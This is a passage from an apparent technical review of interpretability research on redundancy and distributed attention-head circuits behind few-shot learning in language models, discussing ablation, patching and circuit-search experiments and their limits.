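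Head 3 also learned fastest when it was the only active head, which may be why it became the strongest in the full model. But the order in which heads learned alone did not predict how the other heads developed. Head 1 was the second to form in the full model but only the sixth fastest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that the presence of Head 3 may have helped it.

They then kept only Head 3 in the second layer and supplied parts of its circuit ready-made. When they supplied all of the first layer's work, the steep part of the loss curve shortened from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000. When they fixed Head 3's attention on the correct label, so that the model only had to learn to copy it, the loss fell smoothly without a plateau. They conclude that three parts have to develop together: passing on the previous token, matching it to the query, and copying the label. These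 correspond closely to α, β and γ in the smaller model.

A simple model in the paper shows why parts that depend on one another are slow to start learning. If the output depends on the product of three quantities a, b and c, the training signal for a is proportional to b times c. When b and c are both 0.1, a gets about 1% of the signal it would get if both were 1. Supplying b and c removes the delay. The same effect could make additional induction heads easier to learn, since they can use an existing previous-token head. But the clamping experiments followed the formation of only one induction head, so they don't test this explanation.

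The finished model does share its previous-token heads. Singh and colleagues identified three of them in the first layer: heads 1, 2 and 5. When they removed these one at a time, only Head 2 seemed important. They then left just one head active in each layer and checked which pairs could perform above chance:

| First-layer head | Second-layer heads it can support alone |
|---|---|
| Head 1 | Head 3 |
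| Head 2 | Heads 1, 2 and 3 |
| Head 5 | Heads 1 and 3 |

Head 3 can therefore work with any of the three previous-token heads, and Head 2 can support three different induction heads. A diagram linking one previous-token head to one induction head would show a working path through the model but omit most of the connections between these heads.

The remaining five heads in the first layer help determine what the induction heads copy, whereas the three previous-token heads mainly determine where they attend. When Singh and colleagues removed the five heads but held the second layer's attention at its normal pattern, accuracy fell to 34%. When they instead preserved the values that the second layer copies, accuracy stayed at 99%. Removing the three previous-token heads with attention held fixed left accuracy at 99.85%, so the method that Olsson and colleagues used, which also holds attention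 fixed, can make such heads look almost irrelevant.

### Training a model with less reason to copy

Larger models learn from ordinary text, where copying is only one of many useful skills. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one normally, and for the other they ignored the loss on any token that an induction head could predict from a repeated sequence. For example, if "San Antonio" appears twice in a text, the second "San" still counts towards the loss but the second "Antonio" does not. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, although the model still read them as context.

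The change greatly weakened copying. Accuracy on repeated sequences of random tokens was 66% lower, in relative terms, than the ordinary model's, and 89% lower with a stricter version that also ignored tokens very similar to the predictable ones. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80% on prefix matching at some point, compared with one in the model trained to copy less.

The researchers then tested few-shot learning on two kinds of task. In extractive tasks, such as picking one item out of a list, the answer appears in the query. The model with suppressed copying did worse on all but one of the extractive tasks where the difference was statistically significant. Abstractive tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word, require an answer that is not in the query. The model with suppressed copying learned these at about the same point in training as the ordinary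 model, and was more accurate on 13 of the 22 tasks with a significant difference.

A model can answer an abstractive query by copying if one of the examples has the same answer. When Sahin and colleagues excluded such examples, the model with suppressed copying outperformed the ordinary model on 26 of the 28 tasks where they differed significantly. The version with stricter suppression did better than the ordinary model on 16 of 26 such tasks, compared with only 7 of 24 when repeated answers were allowed. Some of the ordinary model's apparent skill at abstractive tasks must therefore have come from copying labels.

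These results are good evidence that a model can learn abstractive tasks without first developing many strong induction heads. Function-vector heads still formed and mattered for these tasks. This weakens the conjecture that function-vector heads must begin as induction heads, though the experiment did not completely eliminate induction.

The training experiment shows that a model can learn abstractive tasks without strong induction heads. It does not show whether an ordinary model uses those heads for such tasks, or whether its function-vector heads could replace them after an ablation. A model trained with little incentive to copy may develop other ways to solve a task, and these may not exist in a model that has relied on induction from the start.

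The experiment also shows a problem with selecting heads by their attention. In the model with suppressed copying, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the probability of the right token, even though they attended to the right place. In the ordinary model, two of the top ten did. Removing all ten at once could therefore have little effect even without redundancy.

Some prefix matching may not result from training to copy. Sahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer from a partly trained model, which already had previous-token heads, and inserted it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Two of the three heads that finally scored highest in the model with suppressed copying also responded to this test. The two models started from the same random weights, so some heads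 seem to begin with a slight tendency toward prefix matching.

### Training a model with more reason to copy

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, made the opposite change. They added snippets to the training text, each consisting of 20 random tokens followed by the same sequence again, the sequence in reverse, or one of the two at random. They inserted a snippet before half of the natural texts at the start of training and steadily reduced this share to zero by the end. They compared the results with models trained only on natural text, using the same amount of computation at each of three sizes (0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters).

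They then removed the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. No layer in these models has more than 24 heads, so this presumably means one head per layer, or about 4% to 8% of all heads. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in average accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks, first after removing induction heads and then after removing random heads.

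| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% / +17.0% | −14.6% / −4.2% | −19.5% / −4.0% |
| With forward copies | −4.9% / +7.3% | −10.3% / +3.8% | −14.5% / −2.6% |
| With reversed copies | −5.3% / +5.3% | −8.3% / −1.2% | −12.9% / +0.7% |
| With a mixture | −19.2% / 0.0% | −12.5% / 0.0% | −8.7% / −4.0% |

At every model size, the model trained only on natural text lost the most performance when its induction heads were removed. Sabry and Belz infer that training on natural text concentrates the computation in a few important heads, while early training on copying produces more heads that can compensate for one another.

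The evidence for this is fairly weak. Removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its accuracy by 17%, so the measurements are noisy or the control has side effects. The pattern also disappears at 0.5 billion parameters if we subtract the effect of random removal. At that size, removing induction heads lowered the natural-text model's accuracy by 10.4 percentage points more than removing random heads did, compared with 14.1 points for the model trained with forward copies and 12.5 for the one trained with the mixture.

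A smaller loss could also mean that a model relies less on induction for these tasks, whether or not it has spare heads. At a billion parameters, the natural-text model was clearly the best at these tasks before any ablation. Among the top-scoring heads in each layer, it had 12 with a positive induction score, while the model trained with forward copies had six. We would expect the opposite if training on copies had produced extra induction heads, although a single head stood out more in the natural-text model. Showing redundancy would require removing progressively more induction heads from each model and finding that the losses in the models trained on copies accelerate once the supposed backups are gone.

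Sabry and Belz acknowledge that they examined only the final models, so they did not see when the heads formed. The added snippets also displaced some natural text, which could itself have affected the results. Their clearest finding is that training can strengthen the attention pattern of induction heads without making the model better at few-shot tasks.

### Does redundancy grow with size and training?

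*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) reports that copying becomes harder to destroy as models grow and train for longer. It examines saved versions of the Pythia models from different points in training. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its results on redundancy are a small part of a much broader theory of how circuits form.

Shortly after copying appeared in the smallest model, removing either of exactly two heads, a previous-token head and an induction head, was enough to destroy it. In the fully trained models with 410 million and one billion parameters, no single head was necessary, and accuracy stayed at 0.95 when any one was removed. Dong then looked for the smallest group of heads whose joint removal destroys copying. This group had one or two heads in small models or early in training, and three in large models late in training.

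That is only a small increase, but the measure can understate the number of spare heads. Suppose a model has three interchangeable previous-token heads and eight interchangeable induction heads. Removing the three previous-token heads stops copying, so the smallest group whose removal stops it has three heads, even though there are eight induction heads. The measure reflects only the least duplicated part of the circuit. It also cannot distinguish redundancy from self-repair.

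Dong concludes that researchers should analyze a circuit soon after it forms, before the capability spreads to other heads. The evidence comes from models of up to 410 million parameters, examined early in training. Across 32 combinations of model, training stage and capability, removing one part of the circuit left a median of 17% of the capability, whereas removing a random head outside the circuit left all of it. But Dong included only cases in which at least two parts were individually necessary. Removing a necessary part is bound to do serious damage, so this result does not show how often young circuits are free of redundancy.

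Dissecting a model early in training is still a sensible way to find heads that single ablations would miss later. Its main weakness is that the early circuit may differ from the one in the finished model. In Dong's experiments, newly formed copying circuits worked only at particular distances between repetitions. In the ordinary model that Sahin and colleagues trained, many heads reached a high prefix-matching score early and then lost much of it. An early circuit is therefore best treated as a list of candidates to test in the later model, along with any heads that have since developed the same function. The method also requires checkpoints from the right stage of training, which developers of large models rarely release.

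These experiments don't measure how much redundancy a frontier model has. The largest models here have about a billion parameters, and the clearest demonstration of redundancy comes from a two-layer transformer trained on one artificial task. A much larger model has more heads that could duplicate one another, but it also has many more skills to learn, and training may use the spare heads for those. The finding that does carry over is that ordinary training can produce redundancy even in a model that could have solved the task with a single induction head.

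## Circuits made of populations of heads

When many heads share a job, researchers can describe what the group reads and writes, then test the group as a whole, without having to identify a short list of indispensable heads. Gao and Gao tried this for few-shot classification in three base models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B), following the computation from the examples to the answer.

The paper's results are good evidence that many weak heads perform the task together, but weaker evidence about why the computation is spread out and whether the listed heads are enough to do it. The paper is a preprint, and its main task is narrow. The model chooses between two invented labels for a short sentence after at most twelve examples.

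### Patching between twin prompts

Most of the experiments compare a prompt with a twin, a second prompt that lines up with it token for token but differs by one change. The change may be replacing an example's sentence with one of the other class, swapping the two labels throughout, or changing the class of the query. Because the tokens line up, one can copy an activation from the twin into the same position in the original run and measure how much the answer changes. If replacing the sentence lowers the margin by 2 nats and copying one head's output from the twin lowers it by 0.1, that head accounts for 5% of the effect.

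Patching copies an activation from a nearly identical prompt, so it disturbs the model less than zeroing a head does, and it isolates one piece of information. To check that this information was the sentence's class rather than its wording, Gao and Gao also swapped in different sentences of the same class and length, which moved the margin by only 0.08 nats.

Exchanging the labels in a prompt lowered Qwen's margin by 7.18 nats. Copying the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer from this twin prompt into the original lowered it by the same amount. (Keys determine where later positions attend, and values determine what they copy.) This match doesn't show where the model stores the information, because it would occur in any transformer, even an untrained one. All the other positions hold the same tokens in both prompts, so once they receive the twin's keys and values, they have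 to compute what they compute in the twin. Locating the information requires narrower patches, such as keys without values or a few layers at a time.

### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a prompt labels pleasant experiences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", and the query is "I slept badly and missed the train". Qwen computes its answer roughly as follows.

Each label token comes to encode both which label it is and the class of the sentence before it. Gao and Gao call this pair a slot. The label's identity comes mostly from the token itself. About twenty writer heads in layers 10 to 23 supply the class by attending from the label token back to that sentence.

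Later heads use the two facts differently. When the researchers changed the class of one sentence, the margin fell by 2.87 nats. Patching only the keys that eight of these heads read at the label tokens lowered it by 0.55, while patching their values raised it by 0.10. When the researchers swapped the labels instead, patching the values lowered the margin by 2.16 and patching the keys raised it by 0.56. The heads therefore find a slot by its class and copy the label from it.

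At the query, two heads in layers 22 and 23 account for much of the encoding of the new sentence's class. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers compare this class with the classes in the slots. For the sentence about the missed train, they attend more to the "bar" tokens than to the "foo" tokens, and they copy what they attend to. They resemble induction heads, but match a class instead of a token. Around a third of the readers' effect on the answer is direct. The rest passes through late feed-forward layers and late attention heads called copiers.

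A gate controls whether the readers do this at all. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect labels that have appeared more than once, and other heads gather this signal at the query. Without it, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy little from the slots. The attention that a reader gives to matching slots is approximately

m = n e^L / (n e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

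where n of the N slots match the query, L is the score of a matching slot, S is the score of the first token and r stands for all other positions. Scores are relative to a non-matching slot, which has a score of 0.

A hypothetical reader with 6 matching slots out of 12, L = 2, S = 6 and a negligible r gives the matching slots 10% of its attention. If the gate lowers S to 3, their share rises to 63%, although the slots match no better. In three strong readers in Qwen, adding the gate signal lowered the first token's score relative to a matching slot by 1.75 to 3.65 nats.

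The path from the gate to the readers is only partly understood. Adding the signal to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin by 0.58 nats. When Gao and Gao kept the signal out of the twenty main readers' queries, the margin still rose by 0.43 nats. They did not find how the signal produced the remaining effect.

Finally, the two dozen heads that write against the latest label partly offset the readers' preference for recent slots. Reordering the examples leaves the average margin unchanged but still moves the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

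### Strong groups of weak heads

The table shows the change in margin, in nats, when Gao and Gao mean-ablated heads on prompts with twelve examples. They chose the groups of heads using one set of prompts and tested them on another.

| Group | Largest effect of removing one head | Removing the whole group | Removing as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 20 readers | −0.09 | −0.74 | +0.02 |
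| Qwen, 24 brakes | +0.13 | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| Llama, 20 readers | −0.09 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| Llama, 24 brakes | +0.12 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

Removing all of Qwen's brakes together nearly tripled the margin, but removing any one of them had little effect. Llama's groups would be even easier to miss by testing heads one at a time, since 271 of the 288 heads tested this way in its upper layers changed the margin by no more than 0.03 nats. Removing Llama's twenty readers had a detectable effect with twelve examples but not with six.

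Patching also supports the idea that the readers work as a group. One experiment copied the outputs of twenty readers from a twin prompt whose correct answer was the other label. With "zorp" and "quil" as the labels, this produced 60% of the change in Qwen, 45% in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3.

The evidence for the writers is less complete. No writer carried more than 5% of the effect of changing a sentence, though the top twenty together carried between 64% and 92%. Removing six named writers did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. This isn't surprising if six writers carry at most 30% of the information, but it could also mean that other heads duplicate their function or compensate when they are removed. Gao and Gao do not report removing all twenty, which would be a more informative test.

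An experiment in SmolLM3 suggests that components that write class information at different depths are not interchangeable. The researchers added this information to the slots on prompts where the model did not supply it. Adding it at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while spreading the same total amount over four layers raised it by 0.56. With twice the amount, the single-layer gain fell to 0.20 and the spread-out gain rose to 0.69. Spreading the addition may work better because each layer builds on what earlier layers wrote, but a large addition at one layer may also push the model into an unusual state.

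Some of the computation is too diffuse to assign to particular heads. In the first twenty layers of Qwen, 636 of the 640 heads at the query position each changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats when removed alone. Removing nearly all of them together lowered the margin by 0.16 nats with "foo" and "bar" as the labels, and by 0.29 nats with "zorp" and "quil". Gao and Gao treat these layers as an input to the circuit.

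### Why does the model use so many readers?

Gao and Gao argue that individual readers carry the right signal but lack output gain, meaning they cannot change the answer's score enough. Each reader they measured already prefers matching slots, but any head's direct contribution is limited to 0.2 nats, so several have to combine their outputs.

This explains why one head is not enough, but not why ninety are involved. At 0.2 nats per head, four heads could supply the 0.68 nats that Qwen averaged on one set of twelve-example prompts. The actual computation is spread over many more heads. When the query changes class, 14 heads account for half of the direct change in the margin, and 46 account for 80%.

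The limit also applies only to direct effects, but readers act largely through later components. Changing the query's class moved the margin by 1.33 nats. Attention in the readers' main layers directly contributed 0.36 nats, and attention in the last six layers contributed 1.12 nats. Later heads can amplify what a reader writes, so the limit on direct output does not determine how many readers the model needs.

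Amplifying three strong readers in Qwen only partly made up for removing the others, which suggests that gain is not the only problem. Gao and Gao first doubled the three heads' output, which raised the margin by 0.40 nats with "zorp" and "quil" as the labels, while doubling three random heads raised it by 0.04. They then removed the other seventeen main readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Quadrupling the output of the remaining three reduced that drop only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made the drop larger.

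They conclude that the other readers carry information these three lack, and that it is still unknown why training spread the work. This weakens their claim elsewhere that a lack of signal plays no part. The failure might also come from the artificial boost, since later layers may not handle such large outputs properly.

Reliability may be another reason for having many readers. A reader's preference for the matching class is about 0.2 to 0.4 nats, but its scores vary by about 0.5 nats from slot to slot. If different readers make different errors, adding their outputs would make the answer more reliable as well as stronger. The experiments do not test this.

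The task does not require a large population of heads. Gao and Gao trained a four-layer model with eight heads per layer on a synthetic version of the task, and one or two readers were enough for a margin of nearly 10 nats. The model had nothing else to learn, so its heads could specialise completely.

The readers in Qwen look distributed rather than redundant. Removing twenty of about ninety lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, about as large as the average margin of 0.68 mentioned above. If any small subset of readers were enough, the drop should have been small. Doubling the output of three readers also strengthened the answer considerably. In a redundant group, extra output should make little difference because the answer would already be saturated.

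However, the heads' contributions are not additive. Gao and Gao tested heads in layers 22 and 23 that they had not yet included in the circuit. With "zorp" and "quil" as the labels, the effects of removing these heads one at a time sum to a loss of only 0.01 nats, but removing them together caused a loss of 0.36 nats. Some heads were harmful only when the others were present. Partial redundancy or self-repair could contribute to this. Comparing the remaining heads' outputs before and after the removal would help to show which, but the paper does not report that comparison.

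### Are the listed heads enough?

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, Gao and Gao kept the listed heads and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the query with values from other prompts that had the same pair of labels. The table gives the resulting margins in Qwen, which has 1,152 heads.

| Heads kept at the query | Margin, "foo" and "bar" | Margin, "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
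| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 listed heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| About 79 random heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 listed heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The 79 heads clearly do better than random heads, but the paper's claim that they preserve about 60% of the margin on both kinds of label overstates the result of this test. They lose 0.28 of 0.55 nats on one kind and 0.47 of 1.14 nats on the other, so they keep 49% and 59%. The 49% is imprecise, because the 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.09 to 0.50 nats. With average outputs as the replacement values, the heads keep 60% and 77%.

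The results depend heavily on the choice of replacement outputs. When Gao and Gao used average outputs from ordinary text, an earlier set of 67 heads did about as badly as no heads at all. Another early version of the test took the replacement outputs from a prompt with the same sentences but the other pair of labels. The 79 heads then appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on "foo" and "bar", but in the corrected test they fall short of it by 0.28 nats.

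The larger set of 189 heads, about 16% of the total, produces a bigger margin than the intact model. These heads can therefore produce the right answer at the query, but the bigger margin does not make them a faithful copy of the model, because Wang and colleagues' faithfulness criterion also counts an overshoot as an error. By that criterion, the set of 79 heads is closer to the model, with errors of 0.28 and 0.47 nats, compared with 0.89 and 1.26 for the set of 189.

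In Llama, a set of 163 out of 672 heads matched the intact model almost exactly on "foo" and "bar" but exceeded it by 0.75 nats on "zorp" and "quil". The overshoot probably comes from leaving out heads that oppose the answer. Most of the 110 additional heads were included because removing each one alone lowered the margin on prompts with meaningful labels. Heads outside the set still affect the result, and the late ones oppose the answer on balance.

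A more basic limit of this test is that it replaces heads only at the query, so the whole model still builds the slots at the label tokens. The result therefore supports the account of how the model reads intact slots, but it does not test whether the listed writers are enough to build them.

The circuit also fails a simple minimality test, since no single reader or brake is necessary in the intact model. Wang and colleagues' version, which removes other heads first, suits a population of heads better. Gao and Gao did not run this version, so some of the 189 heads may be superfluous. They also did not run Wang and colleagues' completeness test. They did check that each group still had its effect on new prompts, which guards against chance findings but can't show that nothing is missing.

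### Circuits drawn between positions

Two earlier accounts describe links between positions in the prompt rather than individual heads. A link from an example's label to the query, for instance, includes every head that moves information between those positions. This makes a distributed computation easier to describe, but it doesn't identify the heads that make up each link.

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, studied sentence classification in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and propose that it happens in three steps. The model first encodes each sentence at the token just before its label, usually a colon. It then merges this encoding into the label token. Finally, it retrieves labels for the query from examples with similar encodings.

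Each step was tested in Llama 3 8B by cutting the links it needs. With all links intact, accuracy was 68.6% with four examples and 50.7% without examples. Cutting the links from the example labels to the query lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, while cutting the same number of random links had almost no effect. The retrieval step therefore matters, but it does not seem to be the only way examples help, because more than 40% of the 17.9-point gain from the examples survived the cut.

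Cho and colleagues attribute the remainder to bypasses. In one possible bypass, the query copies results that the model computed at earlier colons, when it was predicting the labels of earlier examples. Cutting only the links between colons lowered performance by just 1.6 points. The researchers did not cut these links and the retrieval links together, so the small loss doesn't show how much the bypass can contribute when the main route is missing.

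In the merging step, cutting every link from the colon to its label reduced performance by only 3.4 points, although retrieval is supposed to depend on what those links carry. Perhaps label tokens also get the sentence's content by another route, which would fit Gao and Gao's finding that writers attend directly to the words of the sentence. Alternatively, the labels may help the query even without information about which example matches it.

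The circuit has no fixed set of heads. Cho and colleagues count heads by where they attend. In Llama 3 70B, more than half of the heads that attended strongly to the example labels did not favour the correct label. They list reconstructing the behaviour from a minimal set of heads as an open problem.

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, point out that cutting a link shows that it contributes, but not that the proposed circuit is sufficient. They tested sufficiency in Gemma-2 2B by keeping only the links in a proposed circuit. For every other link, they gave all heads keys and values computed from a prompt of random words.

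The simplest circuit lets information flow from each example's input to its own output, and from the outputs and the query to the final position, but not between examples. The table shows accuracy with ten examples, measured on 100 queries per task.

| Task | Full model | Examples kept separate | With selected links between examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
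| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | No links added |

On two of the tasks, later examples carry information from earlier ones, such as the fact that the inputs are countries or that the outputs begin with a capital letter. So on these tasks the model evidently doesn't work out the answer by processing each example independently and adding up the results.

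These circuits are small only in their number of links between positions. Bakalova and colleagues also pruned them at the level of individual heads, using a gradient score adapted from Michel and colleagues (2019) and rescoring the heads after each round. They do not state how many heads remained. Most of the ten strongest function-vector heads for each task did, mainly carrying information from the examples' outputs to the final position.

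Those heads do not select examples that resemble the query. When the researchers replaced the queries or keys on these links with ones from a different prompt for the same task, accuracy barely changed. This seems to conflict with both the readers in Qwen and the retrieval step that Cho and colleagues propose, but the tasks differ in whether the model needs to choose among the examples. Any country and its capital can demonstrate the capital task, but when the model labels sentences, only examples from the query's class have the right label.

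The country task also shows how redundancy can occur between routes. Adding links from each input to later inputs raised the accuracy of the circuit with separate examples from 41% to 81%. Adding links from each output to later outputs instead raised it to 82%. Either set restores most of the missing accuracy, so two different circuits reproduce the behaviour about equally well. Bakalova and colleagues chose the links between inputs because these create fewer paths, and say they did not aim for completeness. Testing whether the full model relies on both routes would require cutting each one alone and then both together.

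Whether a link looks dispensable can also depend on the prompt. For the past-tense task, the researchers replaced seven of the ten examples with verbs such as "put", whose two forms are identical, so these examples fit copying as well as they fit the past tense. The full model still reached 95% accuracy, but the circuit with separate examples fell to 56%. Cutting the links through the separators (the tabs and line breaks, apart from the final one) reduced accuracy to 85%, although the same cut had made no difference when only three examples were ambiguous.

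Patching showed that the model's accuracy depended mostly on the three clear examples. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the activations that the final position read from these examples with activations from a prompt in which every example was clear. Accuracy fell from 90% to 46%, even though the replacements also demonstrated the past tense. In the original prompt, the model had apparently adjusted its representation of the clear examples to account for the ambiguous ones.

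## Interventions designed for redundant mechanisms

If researchers already know the two routes, they need only three runs to cut each one separately and then both together. If they don't know the routes, the main obstacle is the number of combinations they would have to test.

A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads. Testing all the pairs would take six days at one second per test, and testing the 178 million groups of three would take more than five years. There are about 3 × 10²³ groups of ten.

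Testing only pairs of heads can miss redundancy among three or more. If any one of three heads can do a job, the damage appears only when all three are removed. Dong found that larger Pythia models late in training could still copy until three heads were removed together. A search that builds up a group one head at a time, always adding the most damaging head, also fails here, because removing the first two has the same effect as removing idle heads.

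Researchers therefore need another reason to test a particular group of heads. They can start with heads that mattered soon after a circuit formed, or remove one kind of head while leaving another intact, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

### Testing every subset of a small group

Once researchers have chosen a group, they can compare the damage from removing its members together with the damage from removing them separately. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, defines the interaction between two components i and j as

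I(i, j) = Δ({i, j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

where Δ is the fall in the margin. The table applies this formula to four imaginary pairs of heads.

| Relation between the heads | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| Their contributions add | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The second depends on the first | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
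| The second repairs the loss of the first | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | +1.5 |

A positive interaction rules out a simple sum, but it can come from redundancy or self-repair.

Yavuz studied feed-forward neurons instead of attention heads, and chose groups of 12 to make testing all 4,096 subsets feasible. In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to pick the right capital from two cities. Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the correct city's margin over the other by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' effects added up almost perfectly, and no pair interacted noticeably. Zeroing the same group on ten new questions lowered the margin by 24%.

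Zeroing the neurons probably removed a constant that the rest of the model depends on, though the effect looks like that of disrupting a distributed computation of the answer. When Yavuz instead gave the neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. Their values are nearly constant across questions, so there is no sign that they carry information about any particular capital.

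Swapping values between prompts does not show the effect of anything the prompts share, which for few-shot prompts includes the task. To test a head that encodes the instruction "give the opposite", researchers should therefore take the replacement values from a prompt with a different task or with shuffled answers.

Yavuz also looked for disjoint subsets of neurons that each had a large effect. In the capital experiment, eight of the ten questions had two such subsets, each producing at least half of the full effect. This isn't evidence of redundancy, because if 12 neurons contribute equally to a sum, any six produce half of the effect and the other six produce the rest.

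The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and the models then preferred "Simba". Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this kind of patch reversed the preference on 28 of 32 questions. On 17 of those 28, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could reverse it.

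Disturbing one of these subsets is enough to change the right answer, so they are not backups for each other either. They seem to reflect how close the model was to changing its answer, because 13 of the 15 questions with an initial margin below 4 had such subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation.

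The method's main limit is that it is exhaustive only within the chosen group. Yavuz selected neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects. A neuron with a perfect substitute has no individual effect, so it would probably never enter the group. The prompts included three worked examples, but the answers were facts the models had already learned during training, so the results don't show how models learn a task from examples in the prompt.

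### Removing a circuit and searching again

Another approach is to find a circuit, remove it and run the same search on the rest of the model. If the model has a second compact circuit for the task, the search should find it.

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this for sentences that call for either a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing. They measured how strongly four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3 4B, preferred one class of noun to the other. Then they ranked the connections between components by estimated importance and kept just enough of the highest-ranked ones to reproduce 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. The resulting circuit contained less than 2% of the connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other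 models.

Disrupting the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 6% of that difference in every model. Each of the other sets of 20 highly ranked connections they tried disrupting left at least 58%. When they removed the whole circuit and searched again, the best circuit they found reproduced less than 0.05% of the difference.

Disrupting the top 20 connections left between 1.4% and 5.6% of the difference, which is good evidence against assuming that every behaviour has a backup. Searching the remaining model for another circuit recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%, but this adds little, because we wouldn't expect a circuit taken from a failing model to do much better than the model itself. A second search is more useful when the model still works after the first removal, because it can then show which parts preserved the answer.

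This test may also miss some duplicates. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first feed-forward layer, and cutting it could remove information that many later components need, including any that duplicate one another. Punzo and colleagues note that a backup might also be spread over a much larger set of connections.

They did not study few-shot learning. An equivalent test for few-shot learning would be to remove the strongest function-vector heads, score the remaining heads again and see whether others have risen in the ranking. The forum post about number pairs in Llama 3 8B comes closest to this test. In that work, removing heads in two layers was followed by more activity in a later layer.

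### When a search finds several circuits

A second search can also run on the intact model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) penalised each new search for reusing connections that an earlier one selected. For the name task in GPT-2, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections with only 96 in common. Each circuit always preferred the right name when every other connection was set to zero. They also found a circuit with three connections, and could still find good circuits after ruling out any one of them.

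Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task coexist in the normal model, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. But their results suggest that the two larger circuits are not independent substitutes for each other. Removing either circuit alone reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second in place, so if the second worked independently, it should have preserved accuracy.

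Both circuits may need the 96 connections they share. The second circuit may instead work only when most of the model is switched off. GPT-2 has more than 32,000 connections in this analysis, and a search over that many may produce a circuit that can do the task but that the intact model doesn't use.

Arbitrary choices in the search can also produce different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models copying repeated sequences of random words. They ran separate searches with rare words and common words, and repeated each search three times on new data. In the largest model, two circuits shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections when the words were of similar frequency, and 36.6% when the frequencies differed. Most of the variation therefore appeared even when the kind of input stayed the same.

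The circuits also worked in much the same way. Connections that appeared in most of the word groups' circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Connections found in only one group's circuit helped the model copy other groups' words 81% to 97% as much as that group's own words. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the others were not backups. The circuits were overlapping descriptions of one mechanism, and each included different unnecessary connections.

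To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Using the method, they found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

They also found that keeping every output of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, could raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Most researchers studying few-shot learning define a circuit as a set of whole heads, so they use the more generous standard.

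Better search methods may not remove the ambiguity. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested every candidate explanation of very small networks trained on logical functions in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Finding two circuits that each reproduce the behaviour is therefore weak evidence of redundancy in the model. Researchers also need to remove one and check that the model still works.

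Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task depends on the prompt but contains no worked examples. For few-shot learning, the best example of non-unique circuits is Bakalova and colleagues' country task, where either of two sets of links restored most of the missing accuracy.

### Margins as well as right answers

All of these tests can give the wrong result if researchers record only accuracy. Suppose the correct answer leads by a margin of 0.3, and two heads each add 0.2 to that margin. Removing either head leaves the answer correct, but removing both makes it wrong. The heads look redundant when measured by accuracy, although their contributions simply add.

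In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) studied the name task in OLMoE, a model with about one billion parameters active at a time, and removed five heads that attend to the wrong name. The average margin between the two names fell from 3.95 to 0.95, which reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 50 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the heads were unused, because the right name was the model's most likely next token on 58.6% of prompts before the removal and on about 59% afterwards.

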